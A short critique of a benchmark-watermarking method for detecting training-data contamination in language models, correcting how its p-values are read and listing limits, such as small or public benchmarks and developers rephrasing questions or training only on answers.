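Sander and colleagues describe the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model is uncontaminated, but it is the probability of a score at least that high if the model is uncontaminated. An auditor who tested 1,000 clean models would expect about one to have a p-value of 0.001 or less. The p-value also does not measure the effect on accuracy. Eight contaminated steps raised accuracy by about 10 points on all three benchmarks, but the p-values differed enormously, largely because the benchmarks differ in size.

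Watermarking cannot help with benchmarks already public, and it works poorly for very small ones, such as a competition with 30 problems. A developer who wanted to cheat could rephrase the questions to weaken the signal, or compute the training loss only on the answers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models using the loss on the solutions alone, so a watermark in the questions would probably not have revealed those leaks. Sander and colleagues suggest watermarking the answers in such cases, but many benchmark answers are too short to carry a signal.
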